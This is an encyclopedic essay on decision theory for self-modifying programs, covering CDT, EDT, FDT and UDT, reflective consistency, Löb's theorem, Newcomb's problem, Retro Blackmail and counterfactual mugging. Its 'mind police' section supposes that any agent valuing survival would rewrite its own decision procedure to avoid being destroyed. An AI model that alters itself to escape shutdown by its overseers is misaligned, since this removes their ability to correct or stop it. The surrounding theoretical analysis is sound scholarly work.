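# Reflective consistency of counterfactual decision procedures, and the cost of preventing their reasoning failures

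## Counterfactual decision procedures and reflective consistency

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Most decision theories are counterfactual decision procedures, which pick an action by comparing what would happen under each available action, including the ones the agent will not take. Philosophers have argued about how to make that comparison at least since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. From about 2009, writers on the LessWrong forum and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley also asked whether an agent that could inspect and rewrite its own procedure would leave it unchanged. A procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would choose to keep it.

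The question is most pressing for computer programs. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) observe in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour, but anyone who has a program's code can copy or study it.

### A program with only one action

Suppose a deterministic program A can read its own source code. This is possible through quining, a standard technique that lets a program contain a full description of itself. A's world is also a deterministic program, which runs A and pays out according to what A returns. If A can return a or b, and in fact returns a, then "A returns b" is false in the way that "6288 + 1048 = 7337" is false. Nothing could have gone differently, because the output follows from the code.

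But A has to put a value on b in order to choose. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts A's situation with that of a person playing a video game. The player stands outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to results, so choosing means finding the input with the best result. A program inside its world has no such function, because what the program will do is one of the facts about that world. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the task as constructing a world in which a deterministic part does something it doesn't do. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give.

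The program could avoid the question by simply running and seeing what comes out, but that doesn't help whoever is deciding what the program should be. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) examines a cleverer approach, in which the agent imagines using a different procedure f, which really does return b, so that it never has to suppose anything impossible. This works unless someone has predicted the agent by studying its actual procedure, d. To get the prediction right in the imagined world, the agent must then suppose that the predictor finds d behaving like f, which is as impossible as the supposition it was trying to avoid.

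### What the "if" means

Yudkowsky and Soares write the expected utility of an action a as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, U is the utility function, x is what the agent has observed, and the hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did a, then o would happen". The rival theories can all accept this formula. They disagree about the arrow.

Causal decision theory (CDT) interprets the counterfactual arrow as an intervention, P(o | do(a), x). The agent uses a graph of its situation in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate a, it cuts the arrows leading into the node for its own action, sets that node to a, and recomputes everything downstream, leaving the rest unchanged. This formal version comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Inside the graph, the impossibility disappears because the agent treats its own action as a variable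 it can set freely. However, the action has to be a single node, and an accurate description of a computer contains transistors instead. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a machine that may overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A graph without the transistors may leave out that side effect.

An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on its action, using the probabilities P(o | a, x). It judges action a by how good the news would be that it had done a. This requires no causal graph, but if the agent is certain it won't do a, then a has probability zero and the conditional probability becomes 0/0. Near-certainty is hardly better, because the few worlds where the agent does a may be strange. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If a sensible agent took the $1, she probably had a reason, such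 as a man nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if an agent who actually took the $100 had taken the $1 instead, she would just have been poorer.

The arrow can also stand for logical implication. A proof-based agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns a, the utility is u" and takes the action with the best proven utility. This preserves logical connections that causal surgery removes. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Tampering with one display does not affect the other, but if the sum itself were different, both displays would change. The agent also does not need to locate itself or its copies in the world beforehand, because any proof about the payoff has to take them into account. The weakness of this approach is that an implication with a false antecedent is true whatever follows it. Once it is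 provable that A does not return b, both "if A returns b, the utility is a million" and "if A returns b, the utility is zero" are theorems. These spurious counterfactuals can lead an agent to take the worse of two options.

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, keeps Pearl's surgery but performs it on a node for the output of the agent's decision function, in a graph whose arrows represent logical as well as causal dependence. The calculation is easy once the agent has the graph, but finding the logical arrows is an unsolved problem. Causal arrows can in principle be tested with a randomised trial, whereas MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say how an agent could discover logical ones by observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

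### Choosing a policy instead of an action

An agent using CDT or EDT first takes in an observation and then picks an action. Under updateless decision theory (UDT) it picks a policy π, which is a map from every possible observation to an action:

π* = argmax over π of Σ P(o | the algorithm follows π) · U(o).

Here P is the prior, the agent's probabilities before it observes anything. When the agent observes x, it performs π*(x), even if the policy looks bad given x.

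The idea goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). Dai's algorithm starts with a list of programs that might be the world, a utility function over the ways those programs could run, and a subroutine for estimating how they would run given each possible output. It never explicitly updates its probabilities on evidence. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally distinguishes Dai's two versions. In the first, the algorithm finds the best output for the input it has received. In the second, UDT1.1, it finds the best complete map from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, which matters when outputs for different inputs are valuable only in combination.

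Whether an agent chooses by its prior is a separate question from how it reads "if", and MacDermott and colleagues lay out the combinations. They note that an agent that selects a policy is updateless only if it also stops conditioning on what it sees. Each cell in the table below shows what the agent holds fixed or supposes when it computes expected utility.

| | Conditioning | Intervening, causal graph | Intervening, graph with logical arrows |
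|---|---|---|---|
| Action a, after observing x | EDT: a and x | CDT: do(a) and x | Updateful FDT: do(a) and x |
| Policy π, by the prior | Updateless EDT: π | Updateless CDT: do(π) | FDT: do(π) |

MacDermott and colleagues would put Dai's UDT in the bottom right cell with FDT, though they admit that the two are hard to compare because neither is fully formalized. The phrase "the algorithm follows π" in UDT's formula therefore implicitly involves a logical counterfactual, so UDT has the same problems as the available accounts of logical counterfactuals. UDT also depends heavily on the prior. Demski and Garrabrant object that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, and an agent smaller than its world will eventually think of possibilities that its earlier self never considered.

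### Offering the agent a rewrite

A decision procedure is reflectively consistent on a class of problems if an agent using it, when offered a switch that would replace it with a different procedure, would leave the switch alone on every problem in that class. The agent evaluates the switch as it would any other option, using its own beliefs, utility function and interpretation of counterfactuals.

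The class has to exclude problems that pay agents to adopt a particular procedure. If a rich eccentric paid a fortune to anyone who adopted the rule "take whichever action comes first in the alphabet", agents with good procedures would adopt it, and nobody would learn anything about the procedures they gave up. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude problems that reward or punish a procedure as such. A problem is fair if its payoff depends on actions or predictions of actions.

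CDT is not reflectively consistent even on fair problems. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box according to a forecast of the agent's choice. A CDT agent that expects to face this problem would rewrite itself before the forecast. Yudkowsky (2010) similarly claims in *Timeless Decision Theory* that, on a large class of problems, causal and evidential agents would both choose to imitate an agent using his theory, a forerunner of FDT.

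A reflectively consistent decision procedure is not necessarily a good one. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, gives UDT and "son of CDT" (the procedure that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to use) as two procedures that seem reflectively consistent in different ways. An agent that starts with a bad procedure may therefore rewrite itself once, end up with a mediocre procedure, and see no reason to change again.

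Reflective stability is a stronger property than reflective consistency. A definition on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold. A satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, which the definition counts as reflective consistency. But it can also approve of becoming a maximiser if that clears the threshold too, so it may not remain a satisficer. A property is reflectively stable only if agents that have it approve no replacement that lacks it. Wanting to make paperclips is normally stable in this sense, because an agent that wants paperclips expects fewer of them from a successor that wants something else. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski calls this kind of persistence "tiling" and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT.

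### Keeping to a plan

An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it judged best beforehand. The familiar failure is impatience, as when someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but takes the $100 on day 30. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* uses it to introduce the topic. The inconsistency comes from how the person weighs delay, and discounting at a constant rate removes it. CDT and EDT agents can abandon their plans even if they discount at a constant rate, merely because they have observed something in the meantime.

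An agent that foresees dropping today's plan has a reason to rewrite itself today, if it can, so the two kinds of consistency tend to fail together. They are still different properties, because a person can break a plan when no switch is available, and the switch tests what an agent would choose at one particular moment.

Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that a failure of either kind need not be a fault. He states dynamic consistency as the principle that an agent could rationally choose a plan in advance if and only if it could rationally carry out the plan at each step. In his view, this principle assumes control that the agent lacks, because an agent directly controls only its present act. For the purposes of choice, its future acts are like someone else's, and two people can each choose rationally even if a different pair of choices would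 have suited both of them better. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. They report that some defenders of CDT, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept temporal inconsistency as rational.

Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent able to bind itself before the forecast in Newcomb's problem should do so. In his terms, binding turns the later self into an automaton that executes a plan and no longer decides anything. The two camps therefore agree that a CDT agent would press the switch, and disagree only about whether pressing it counts against CDT. The test does not settle which procedure deserves the word "rational", but Schwarz's argument does not undermine its use for predicting what a program with access to its own code would turn itself into.

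### Two meanings of "original values"

A rewrite may look good to the agent that results from it, so the standard has to come from the original agent. "Consistent with the original agent's values" can mean consistent with its utility function combined with the agent's current beliefs, or with its utility function and prior together.

Suppose a rewrite would reduce an agent's utility by 1 if a fair coin lands heads and increase it by 3 if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the rewrite is worth (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, and both standards favour it. After the agent sees heads, the rewrite is worth −1 under its present beliefs but still 1 under its prior. "Stay true to your original values" now supports two opposite answers, even though the agent's utility function has not changed. A UDT agent follows the prior. In counterfactual mugging, the same gap between the two valuations arises when the agent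 is asked for money, and the gap is wider in a variant that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact.

An agent's judgment of the switch depends on how it constructs counterfactuals, as well as on its utility function and prior. Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean preferences combined with a way of constructing counterfactuals. They show that a CDT agent's optimization target changes over time even when its preferences stay fixed, because at each moment it builds a new causal model from its current standpoint.

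### What an agent can prove about itself

Proof-based agents need a formal theory to prove things in, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a short set of axioms about zero, the next number, addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite string of symbols, which can be encoded as a number, so PA can express claims about its own proofs. The notation □φ means "PA proves φ".

PA proves □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ", only for sentences φ that it already proves. This is Löb's theorem, which Demski and Garrabrant write as □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

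Löb's theorem has an odd consequence for a program that searches through all PA proofs one by one for a proof that it will print 1, and prints 1 if it finds one. Let φ be "the program prints 1". If a proof of φ exists, the search will reach it and the program will print 1. PA can verify that reasoning, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so the program finds a proof and prints 1 rather than searching forever.

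Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Let φ be "0 = 1". Because PA refutes φ, □φ → φ amounts to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent. This matters for rewriting because an agent that reasons in PA and is considering a successor that will also act on PA proofs cannot prove, in PA, that whatever the successor proves is true. Demski and Garrabrant refer to a "Löbian obstacle" to trusting reasoners more powerful than oneself.

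All this concerns what an agent could prove with unlimited time, but real agents have finished very few of the proofs available to them. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent knows but that it has not computed. An agent may know its own code and the rules of logic and still not know its output. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An ideal Bayesian agent that knew its own code would therefore also know its action.

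If an agent is logically uncertain about what it will return, "A returns b" has a probability above zero and the agent can condition on it, but the resulting counterfactual may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that is almost sure it always takes the left path, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects disaster on the right, and goes left for that reason alone. Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful. They argue that reasonable heuristics for impossible suppositions must exist, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Dai's original algorithm left a gap for such heuristics. It uses a subroutine called "mathematical intuition" to estimate how the world-programs would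 run, and Dai describes what the subroutine should deliver but not how it would work.

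## Newcomb's problem: an agent that would rewrite itself

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B.

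In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), Nozick imagined a predictor who, as far as the chooser knew, had never been wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares give her a 99% success rate. An agent that takes only box B ("one-boxing") can then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that takes both boxes ("two-boxing") will usually find box B empty, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives its expected payoff as 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. One-boxers come out ahead on average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

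An EDT agent takes one box, because doing so is evidence that box B is full. A CDT agent takes both. Suppose it thinks that box B is full with probability q. Its action cannot affect q, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for any q. Schwarz describes another argument for two-boxing, in which a friend has looked inside box B. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both boxes, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it.

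CDT recommends two-boxing only if the agent is sure that it is the real agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor that simulates the agent. An agent that might be the simulation has a causal reason to one-box, because the simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. If the agent cares about the money its real counterpart will receive, one-boxing is worthwhile once the chance of being the simulation exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The argument about rewriting concerns CDT agents that have no such doubt.

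### Before the scan and after it

Suppose a CDT agent can edit its own code. On Monday it learns that the predictor will scan the code on Tuesday and that the boxes will be ready on Wednesday.

If the agent edits itself on Monday so that it will one-box, the edit affects what the predictor finds on Tuesday. By CDT's calculation, this raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the edit. By Tuesday evening, the same edit can no longer affect what is in the box and would only cost the agent $1,000. An agent that didn't edit itself on Monday therefore leaves its code alone and two-boxes on Wednesday.

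Monday's reasoning may explain much of the appeal of one-boxing. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned as EDT does. Most argued that committing to one box would make the predictor likely to put the million in. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that they should also one-box when both boxes are transparent. EDT recommends two-boxing in that version because the agent can already see what is in the boxes.

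For CDT, an edit made before the prediction matters only if it can influence the prediction. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes a predictor who forecasts a CDT agent's choice before the agent chooses, makes an identical forecast afterwards, and then looks at the choice itself. Both forecasts match the choice. But neither is an effect of it, so the agent treats its choice as independent of both. According to the post, the agent can never learn otherwise, however often it watches this happen, although it will readily believe that someone can predict other agents.

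### What the successor still loses

Soares and Fallenstein work out how a CDT agent would rewrite itself at time t if it could choose any successor. The successor would evaluate all its later decisions by causal counterfactuals constructed at t. In effect, it would judge each option by what would have followed if the rewrite at t had made it choose that option. Forecasts based on the new code vary with the option considered, while forecasts based on the old code stay fixed.

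An agent that rewrote itself on Monday would therefore one-box against the predictor who scanned it on Tuesday. But if another predictor had scanned it on Sunday and set out her own pair of boxes, the rewritten agent would take both of hers and probably find only $1,000. In the discussion of *Can you control the past*, a commenter called dxu points out that it would do this even if the earlier predictor could foresee the rewrite.

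The successor has the same trouble with copies. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the agent can edit itself before the copying, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the edit and both will get 2. If the copying has already happened and each copy can edit only itself, CDT recommends no change. If a copy thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so both defect and get 1. Programs that can read each other's code might be able to cooperate another way, but these two can rely only on being identical.

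Retro Blackmail, also from Soares and Fallenstein, is harder to dismiss as a case of acting too late. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and has a chance to edit itself before he decides. An agent disposed to edit itself to refuse would be safe, because the researcher could predict the edit from the original code.

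A CDT agent does not make the edit. The researcher is studying the original code, and nothing the agent does now can change it. If he is going to release the virus anyway, refusing to pay will cost the agent $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the edit. Rewriting itself earlier would not help either, because the researcher has the code the agent started with. Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT agent that chooses whole policies would still pay him.

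### Should a theory endorse its own use?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. A theory that ranks another procedure above itself is "not self-recommending", a term that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Skyrms and to Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). CDT's critics consider this a serious defect, because anyone who follows such a theory faithfully will abandon it when given the chance. An early forum post, *Newcomb's Problem standard positions*, applies the same test to programs and promises a theory whose agents "see no need to modify their own source code".

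Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they know, FDT meets this standard on fair problems. An FDT agent one-boxes on Wednesday without having rewritten itself on Monday. It supposes that its decision function returns "one box" everywhere, including in the predictor's model of it, in which case the box is probably full.

Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. If someone who is good at spotting people who will choose irrationally pays each of them a million dollars, those people will be rich but still irrational. Meacham accepts that this is a consistent explanation of why CDT agents end up poorer, but he doesn't find it very satisfying. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor doesn't care how an agent reasons and would pay any agent that predictably took one box.

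Causalists also compare one-boxing to giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be good news about one's health but would not prevent the cancer, and to causalists one-boxing looks like the same mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares test the analogy by offering a CDT agent an early binding commitment in each case. The agent accepts the commitment to one-box and rejects the commitment not to smoke, so the two cases must differ in some way that matters by CDT's own standards. A causalist can agree, because committing to one-box before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box, while choosing to one-box after the prediction does not.

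Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) would blame the agent's inability to commit. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last. Eve gains utility equal to the size of each piece she eats, but loses 10 if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, she would do well. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that rational agents who lack this power can be exploited in certain situations, and that this is not a fault in the agents.

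Meacham generalizes their defence into the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The principle would excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem, since a CDT agent that could bind itself before the scan would get rich. Meacham rejects the principle, but even if it is correct, it doesn't excuse CDT in Retro Blackmail, where the agent understands the situation and can bind itself but declines to.

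The causalist's simplest argument for two-boxing is that a one-boxer could have had $1,000 more, whatever the predictor did. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, found a case called Newcomb insurance in which the same complaint applies to CDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses this case. Box A is empty, and box B contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing inside box B, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, while a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. Once a CDT agent has chosen its boxes, it trusts the predictor and bets "right". Whether it one-boxed or two-boxed, it would have had $50 more by making the other choice and betting "wrong", whatever the prediction was.

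The power to bind oneself is not always worth having. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adds the option of tossing a coin to decide how many boxes to take, where the predictor can foresee the decision to toss but not how the coin will land. On the version of CDT he examines, an agent that chooses its boxes and its bet separately can one-box, bet "right" and collect $125. An agent that chooses both together cannot settle on that plan, because once it expects box B to be full, it prefers to two-box and bet "wrong", which would pay $175. The only plan it can rationally stick to is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which pays $75 on average. The predictor gives worse options to agents with more control over their later choices, so a CDT agent that has this control shouldn't use it.

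In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) questions whether FDT agents do better at all. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless the agent pays $1. He is an excellent predictor, but this time he has wrongly expected an FDT agent to pay. The FDT agent refuses and is ruined, while a CDT agent in the same position pays the dollar and avoids ruin. FDT's advantage appears only when the comparison includes how often each kind of agent faces blackmail. Schwarz accepts that this is the right comparison for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime, but he doesn't think it settles what an agent already facing blackmail should do. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* similarly describes critics as judging the agent's conduct in the unlucky branch and defenders as judging the policy that made the branch unlikely.

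An agent considering a rewrite is in the engineer's position, so the relevant comparison on Monday is between policies. Schwarz argues that even then, the engineer can leave the decision procedure alone and change what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, twins get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If each twin cares as much about the other's sentence as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing and sometimes better, so CDT agents with these values can cooperate. An agent might therefore serve its original values best by giving them up. Schwarz admits that his caring CDT agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never occur in a world like ours. This reply is more persuasive when applied to people than to programs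 that others can copy and inspect.

He also describes a case in which FDT seems to make life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have existed, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having children, whereas a CDT agent would remain childless and content. Now suppose that he and his father both had the chance to switch to CDT. If FDT recommended switching, his father would have switched too and had no children. So FDT would recommend against switching, even though FDT agents are worse off than CDT agents in this case.

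### The mind police

Suppose a predictor, the "mind police", scans every agent's code and destroys any agent that uses decision theory X. If X gives any weight to the agent's survival, an agent that uses X and hears about the predictor in time will replace X with something else. This is true whether X is CDT, EDT, FDT or UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a milder version, in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 only to agents that follow EDT. Schwarz imagines someone who gives FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents excellent ones, and notes that an engineer in that world would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

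Therefore, no sensible theory is reflectively consistent on every problem. The rule "never change your code" would be, but an agent following it would let the mind police destroy it. Much of the argument between CDT and its rivals is about which class of problems a theory should be reflectively consistent on.

Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude the mind police as unfair, but they concede they have no precise definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on actions, yet an FDT agent can never escape it, while CDT and EDT agents might. Intuitively, this is unfair to FDT, and a fair comparison would punish a CDT agent for matching a copy of a CDT agent. Nobody has given a general rule for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

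Schwarz doubts that there is a neutral definition of a fair problem. A causalist can agree that the payoff in a fair problem depends only on the agent's behaviour, and still say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff there also depends on the contents of box B, which the agent cannot control. If "depend" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz sees a reading of "depend" that favours FDT on many problems, but thinks it is tailored to FDT.

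His objection weakens FDT's claim to be the best theory on all fair problems. It doesn't undermine the more limited finding that a CDT agent will rewrite itself whenever it expects others to read its code and respond to the choices they foresee. That class of problems can be described clearly without mentioning fairness, and it matters to anyone building a program whose code others will read.

### Why trust CDT's verdict on itself?

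The argument from Monday's edit uses CDT to show that an agent should stop using CDT. Either CDT is correct and there was no error to repair, or it is mistaken and its calculation that the edit is worth $979,000 might be mistaken too.

A critic could answer that the argument never relies on CDT being true, and assumes it only to find fault with it, as in a proof by contradiction. But such a proof needs a contradiction, and none has been derived from CDT. "Edit your code on Monday" and "if you didn't, take both boxes on Wednesday" are consistent instructions about different choices. They count against CDT only with the further premise that a correct theory recommends its own use, which causalists reject.

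Another reply appeals to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments, any of which can be revised, until they fit together. Nobody can evaluate a decision procedure without using some procedure. An agent that starts with CDT can treat its judgment about Monday's edit as provisional, look for a theory that explains the judgment, and then check whether the judgment also follows from the new theory. Here it does, because CDT, EDT and FDT all imply that it is better to be a one-boxer when the predictor arrives with her scanner. The agent can therefore keep the judgment even if CDT turns out to be wrong.

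The reply gives less support to the further step from CDT to FDT. CDT recommends a successor that two-boxes against anyone who scanned it before the rewrite. To reach FDT, the agent must also conclude that the date of its rewrite is an arbitrary cutoff, and nothing in CDT suggests this, because for CDT that date marks where the rewrite's influence begins. Someone who finds it absurd to treat Sunday's predictor differently from Tuesday's may give up the causal reading of "if". A causalist who is equally sure that no choice can affect a box that is already full or empty will instead give up the demand for self-endorsement, and reflective equilibrium allows either adjustment.

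A program that only carries out CDT's calculations has no reason to keep weighing those judgments, as a philosopher can. Soares and Fallenstein therefore warn designers against starting a system with CDT and leaving it to improve its own decision theory. The system would make the edits that CDT recommends and resist the others, including the one that would protect it from Retro Blackmail.

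## Counterfactual mugging: paying for an outcome that did not happen

An EDT agent does well in Newcomb's problem without rewriting itself. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov describes a problem in which CDT and EDT agents would both want to rewrite themselves. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails.

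The agent had never heard of this game before the toss and will never meet Omega again, so it has signed no contract and has no reputation to protect. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic. If the toss depended on a quantum event, then on the many-worlds interpretation, a version of the agent in another branch of the universe would actually have received $10,000. With a deterministic coin, there is essentially no such branch.

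### What paying is worth

Let p be the probability of heads. A policy of paying on tails is worth

V(pay) = 10,000p − 100(1 − p),

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. For a fair coin, paying is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950. It breaks even at p = 100/10,100, which is just under 1%, so the policy is a good one even if the coin is heavily biased towards tails. Once the agent has seen tails, p is 0 and paying is worth −$100.

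These figures assume that every dollar is equally valuable, but the case for the policy hardly depends on this. With a fair coin, the policy benefits anyone who would gain more from receiving $10,000 than they would lose by giving up $100.

After tails, CDT recommends refusing to pay because paying causes only a loss. EDT also recommends refusing because, although paying would be evidence that Omega would have rewarded the agent on heads, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails.

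### Rewriting before the toss

Suppose an agent that updates on its observations hears about the game the day before. It can foresee that on tails it will compare losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuse to pay. Omega can foresee this too, so the agent would get nothing on heads either, and keeping its procedure is worth $0. A successor that pays on tails would lose $100 half the time and receive $10,000 the other half, so the agent should be willing to spend up to $4,950 to rewrite itself this way.

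As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent has to rewrite itself before the prediction. An EDT agent would also rewrite itself after the prediction if it hadn't learned how the coin landed, because doing so would be evidence that Omega had predicted payment. Once either agent has seen tails, it declines the rewrite because it would lose $100.

A UDT agent does not need to modify itself to pay. It compares policies using its prior, under which paying on tails is worth $4,950 more than refusing, so it pays when Omega asks. If, after tails, someone offered it a free switch to a procedure that updates, switching would save it $100. But a policy of accepting such offers amounts to a policy of not paying, which is worth $0 under the prior, so the agent would decline. This stability has some practical value because self-modification is itself risky, according to LessWrong's article on UDT.

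The updating agent's successor is not quite a UDT agent. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls it "Son of X", where X is the original theory, and observes that its commitments depend on what X endorsed when the agent rewrote itself. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday, its successor will pay if a coin lands tails on Tuesday. If the agent already knew on Monday that a coin had landed tails on Sunday, the successor will refuse to pay on that toss. A UDT agent would also refuse if its builders had put Sunday's result into its prior.

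UDT's advice to pay also depends on how probable the agent's prior makes predictors that it may never meet. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, an equally honest predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − q the probability of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950(1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000q, so a UDT agent pays only if q is below about 33%. It can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega turned up, since that would be updating. If its prior makes the two equally likely, it keeps its $100.

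### Whose values does the payer serve?

The payer follows the policy that maximizes expected utility under its prior rather than under its present beliefs. It is certain that the coin landed tails, and that paying will cost it $100 without causing anyone to receive the $10,000.

In one argument for paying, the agent imagines that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I simulated you and you refused." The agent would then wish it were the sort that pays. Before learning the result, it should want to be that sort of agent, which it can be only if it actually pays when Omega asks. Demski and Garrabrant use the same idea when they describe UDT as doing whatever the agent's earlier self would have committed to.

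The case for refusing is that the agent made no commitment and knows the coin landed tails. It can accept that its disposition to refuse would have cost it $10,000 on heads, but deny that this matters now. The appeal to commitment is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that takes one box learns that it was in effect committed to one-boxing all along and gets the million. An agent that refuses Omega learns that it was never committed to paying, and it keeps $100. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni objects to judging a later self's choice by what an earlier self would have wanted. He sees no independent justification for measuring "winning" from any perspective other than the choosing agent's.

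Payers do better on average, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because the average includes the heads world and the two sides disagree about whether that world should still count. A better argument for paying is that people think about decision procedures in advance, to guide later choices, and at that point both outcomes are open and paying is the better policy. Dismissing the heads world because the coin landed tails also relies on an assumption, that an agent should choose by its updated beliefs.

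Defenders of paying add that an updating agent's refusal differs from an ordinary change of mind. Someone who sets out for a shop can sensibly turn back on learning that it is closed. But it would be odd to turn back for that reason after deciding to go even if the shop was closed. An updating agent does something similar. Beforehand, it wants to pay if the coin lands tails, but once the coin does, it no longer wants to, even though it had already allowed for that outcome.

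This is a good reason to build an agent that pays. It is less persuasive to an agent that had never thought about such cases before meeting Omega. Some defenders answer that every agent is shaped by its builders or by evolution, and that this shaping is hard to separate from thinking ahead. On this view, an agent may reasonably refuse a few times before it learns to pay, but it shouldn't refuse forever. That concedes a good deal, because Nesov's agent meets Omega only once.

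Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently proposed a symmetrical version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 however it lands. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other outcome. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while an agent that always refuses gets nothing. An agent that ignores the outcome that didn't happen can therefore end up poorer in the actual world.

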